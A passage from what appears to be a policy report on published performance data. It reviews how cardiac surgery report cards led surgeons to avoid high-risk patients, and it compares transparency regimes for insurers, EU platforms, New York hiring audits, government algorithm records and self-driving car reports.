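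Surgeons could lower both rates by refusing the sickest patients. *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (Schneider and Epstein, 1996) describes a survey of cardiologists and heart surgeons in Pennsylvania, which also published death rates. In the survey, 63% of surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. Most cardiologists also said that the published rates had little or no influence on where they sent patients. These were opinions, and doctors who disliked the reports had a reason to exaggerate the harm.

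Medicare records showed more favourable results in New York. *The Effects of New York's Bypass Surgery Provider Profiling on Access to Care and Patient Outcomes in the Elderly* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) reported that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in the state between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. It found no sign that hospitals were sending more patients out of state.

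Comparing only patients who had the operation cannot settle the matter, because it leaves out those whom surgeons refused. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) instead examines elderly patients who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery, because surgeons cannot choose who has a heart attack. It uses records from 1987 to 1994 to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states before and after publication. After publication, the patients given bypasses in the two states were healthier relative to those elsewhere, by about 4 to 5% as measured by their hospital spending in the previous year. Sicker heart attack patients did worse, and treatment costs rose. The report cards also seem to have helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but the paper concludes that they did harm overall, at least in the short run.

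Later research found a similar reluctance to perform angioplasty, in which doctors open a blocked artery from inside. Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues (2012) compared states that published death rates for the procedure with states that did not. Among Medicare patients with heart attacks in 2010, 37.7% had an angioplasty in the reporting states and 42.7% in the others. Overall death rates did not differ reliably, so some of the procedures doctors avoided may have done little good.

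Leaving high-risk cases out of published figures can make doctors less reluctant to take them. In 2006, New York began excluding some patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood, from its published angioplasty results. McCabe, Waldo and colleagues (2016) found that doctors then performed angioplasty on more patients with shock after a heart attack, and that fewer of these patients died in hospital. Other improvements in care may have contributed.

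A benefits agency could face the same behaviour if it published each team's catch rate and let teams choose their cases. Reviewers would take the files with obvious errors and leave harder ones, such as those with forged payslips, to someone else. Assigning files at random would prevent this, as would measuring every team on the same seeded errors.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did organisations comply? | Could people use the data? | Did behaviour change? | Did anyone game the figures? |
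|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health insurers | Mostly, among the largest | With difficulty; few counts and no detail by service | Too early to tell; Massachusetts acted on better data | No evidence so far |
| EU platforms | They filed reports but withheld content in most Appeals Centre cases | Partly; researchers found many inconsistencies | YouTube began to share content; platforms carried out few decisions in campaign groups' cases | Not shown |
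| New York hiring audits | Few posted audits, and nobody knows how many had to | Only after hundreds of hours of work | Some employers gave up the tools | Employers could define themselves out of the law |
| UK records | Departments met the deadline | As descriptions only | Unknown | No performance figures to game |
| US federal inventories | Agencies published them, with many blanks | Partly | Unknown | Not shown, though agencies classify their own uses |
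| Self-driving cars | Companies reported yearly | Poorly; counts were not comparable | The state replaced the measure | Possible but not proved |
| Hospital report cards | Yes | Yes, but few cardiologists relied on them | Death rates fell | Yes, at least some selection of patients |

The insurers' results support their trade association's warning that percentages alone mislead. But the remedy in this case is to publish more data, since counts and figures for each service would have resolved much of the confusion. Massachusetts's experience supports the argument that detailed data help governments find pointless procedures. There is little sign yet that patients use the postings to choose a plan, one of CMS's main hopes.

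The European case supports the view that publishing data can expose a review process that seldom happens in practice. Without the centre's figures, few people would know that most suspended users who asked for an independent check did not get one. The case also gives grounds for scepticism about publication, because platforms could read that an outside body disagreed with them most of the time and still leave the posts as they were.

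New York City's experience weakens the case for publication duties that exempt decisions involving a person, and for letting each organisation post its results wherever it likes. The UK's experience undermines the objection that publication costs too much, at least for short descriptions by central departments. The blank answers in the American inventories show that making a question mandatory achieves little if nobody insists on an answer.

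The California and hospital cases most support the fear that publishing a figure will distort the work it measures. In California, the problem arose because companies could decide which events to count, and the state responded by making the measures more precise rather than withholding the data. The hospital evidence is more serious because some patients may have been harmed, although death rates also fell. New York's later change suggests that excluding cases likely to fail whatever the doctor does from the published figures can reduce the harm.

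None of these cases shows whether fraudsters will exploit the data, as some fear. Nearly all the published figures concern medical treatment, moderation, hiring or driving, and the British and American records that mention fraud checks omit how well those checks work.
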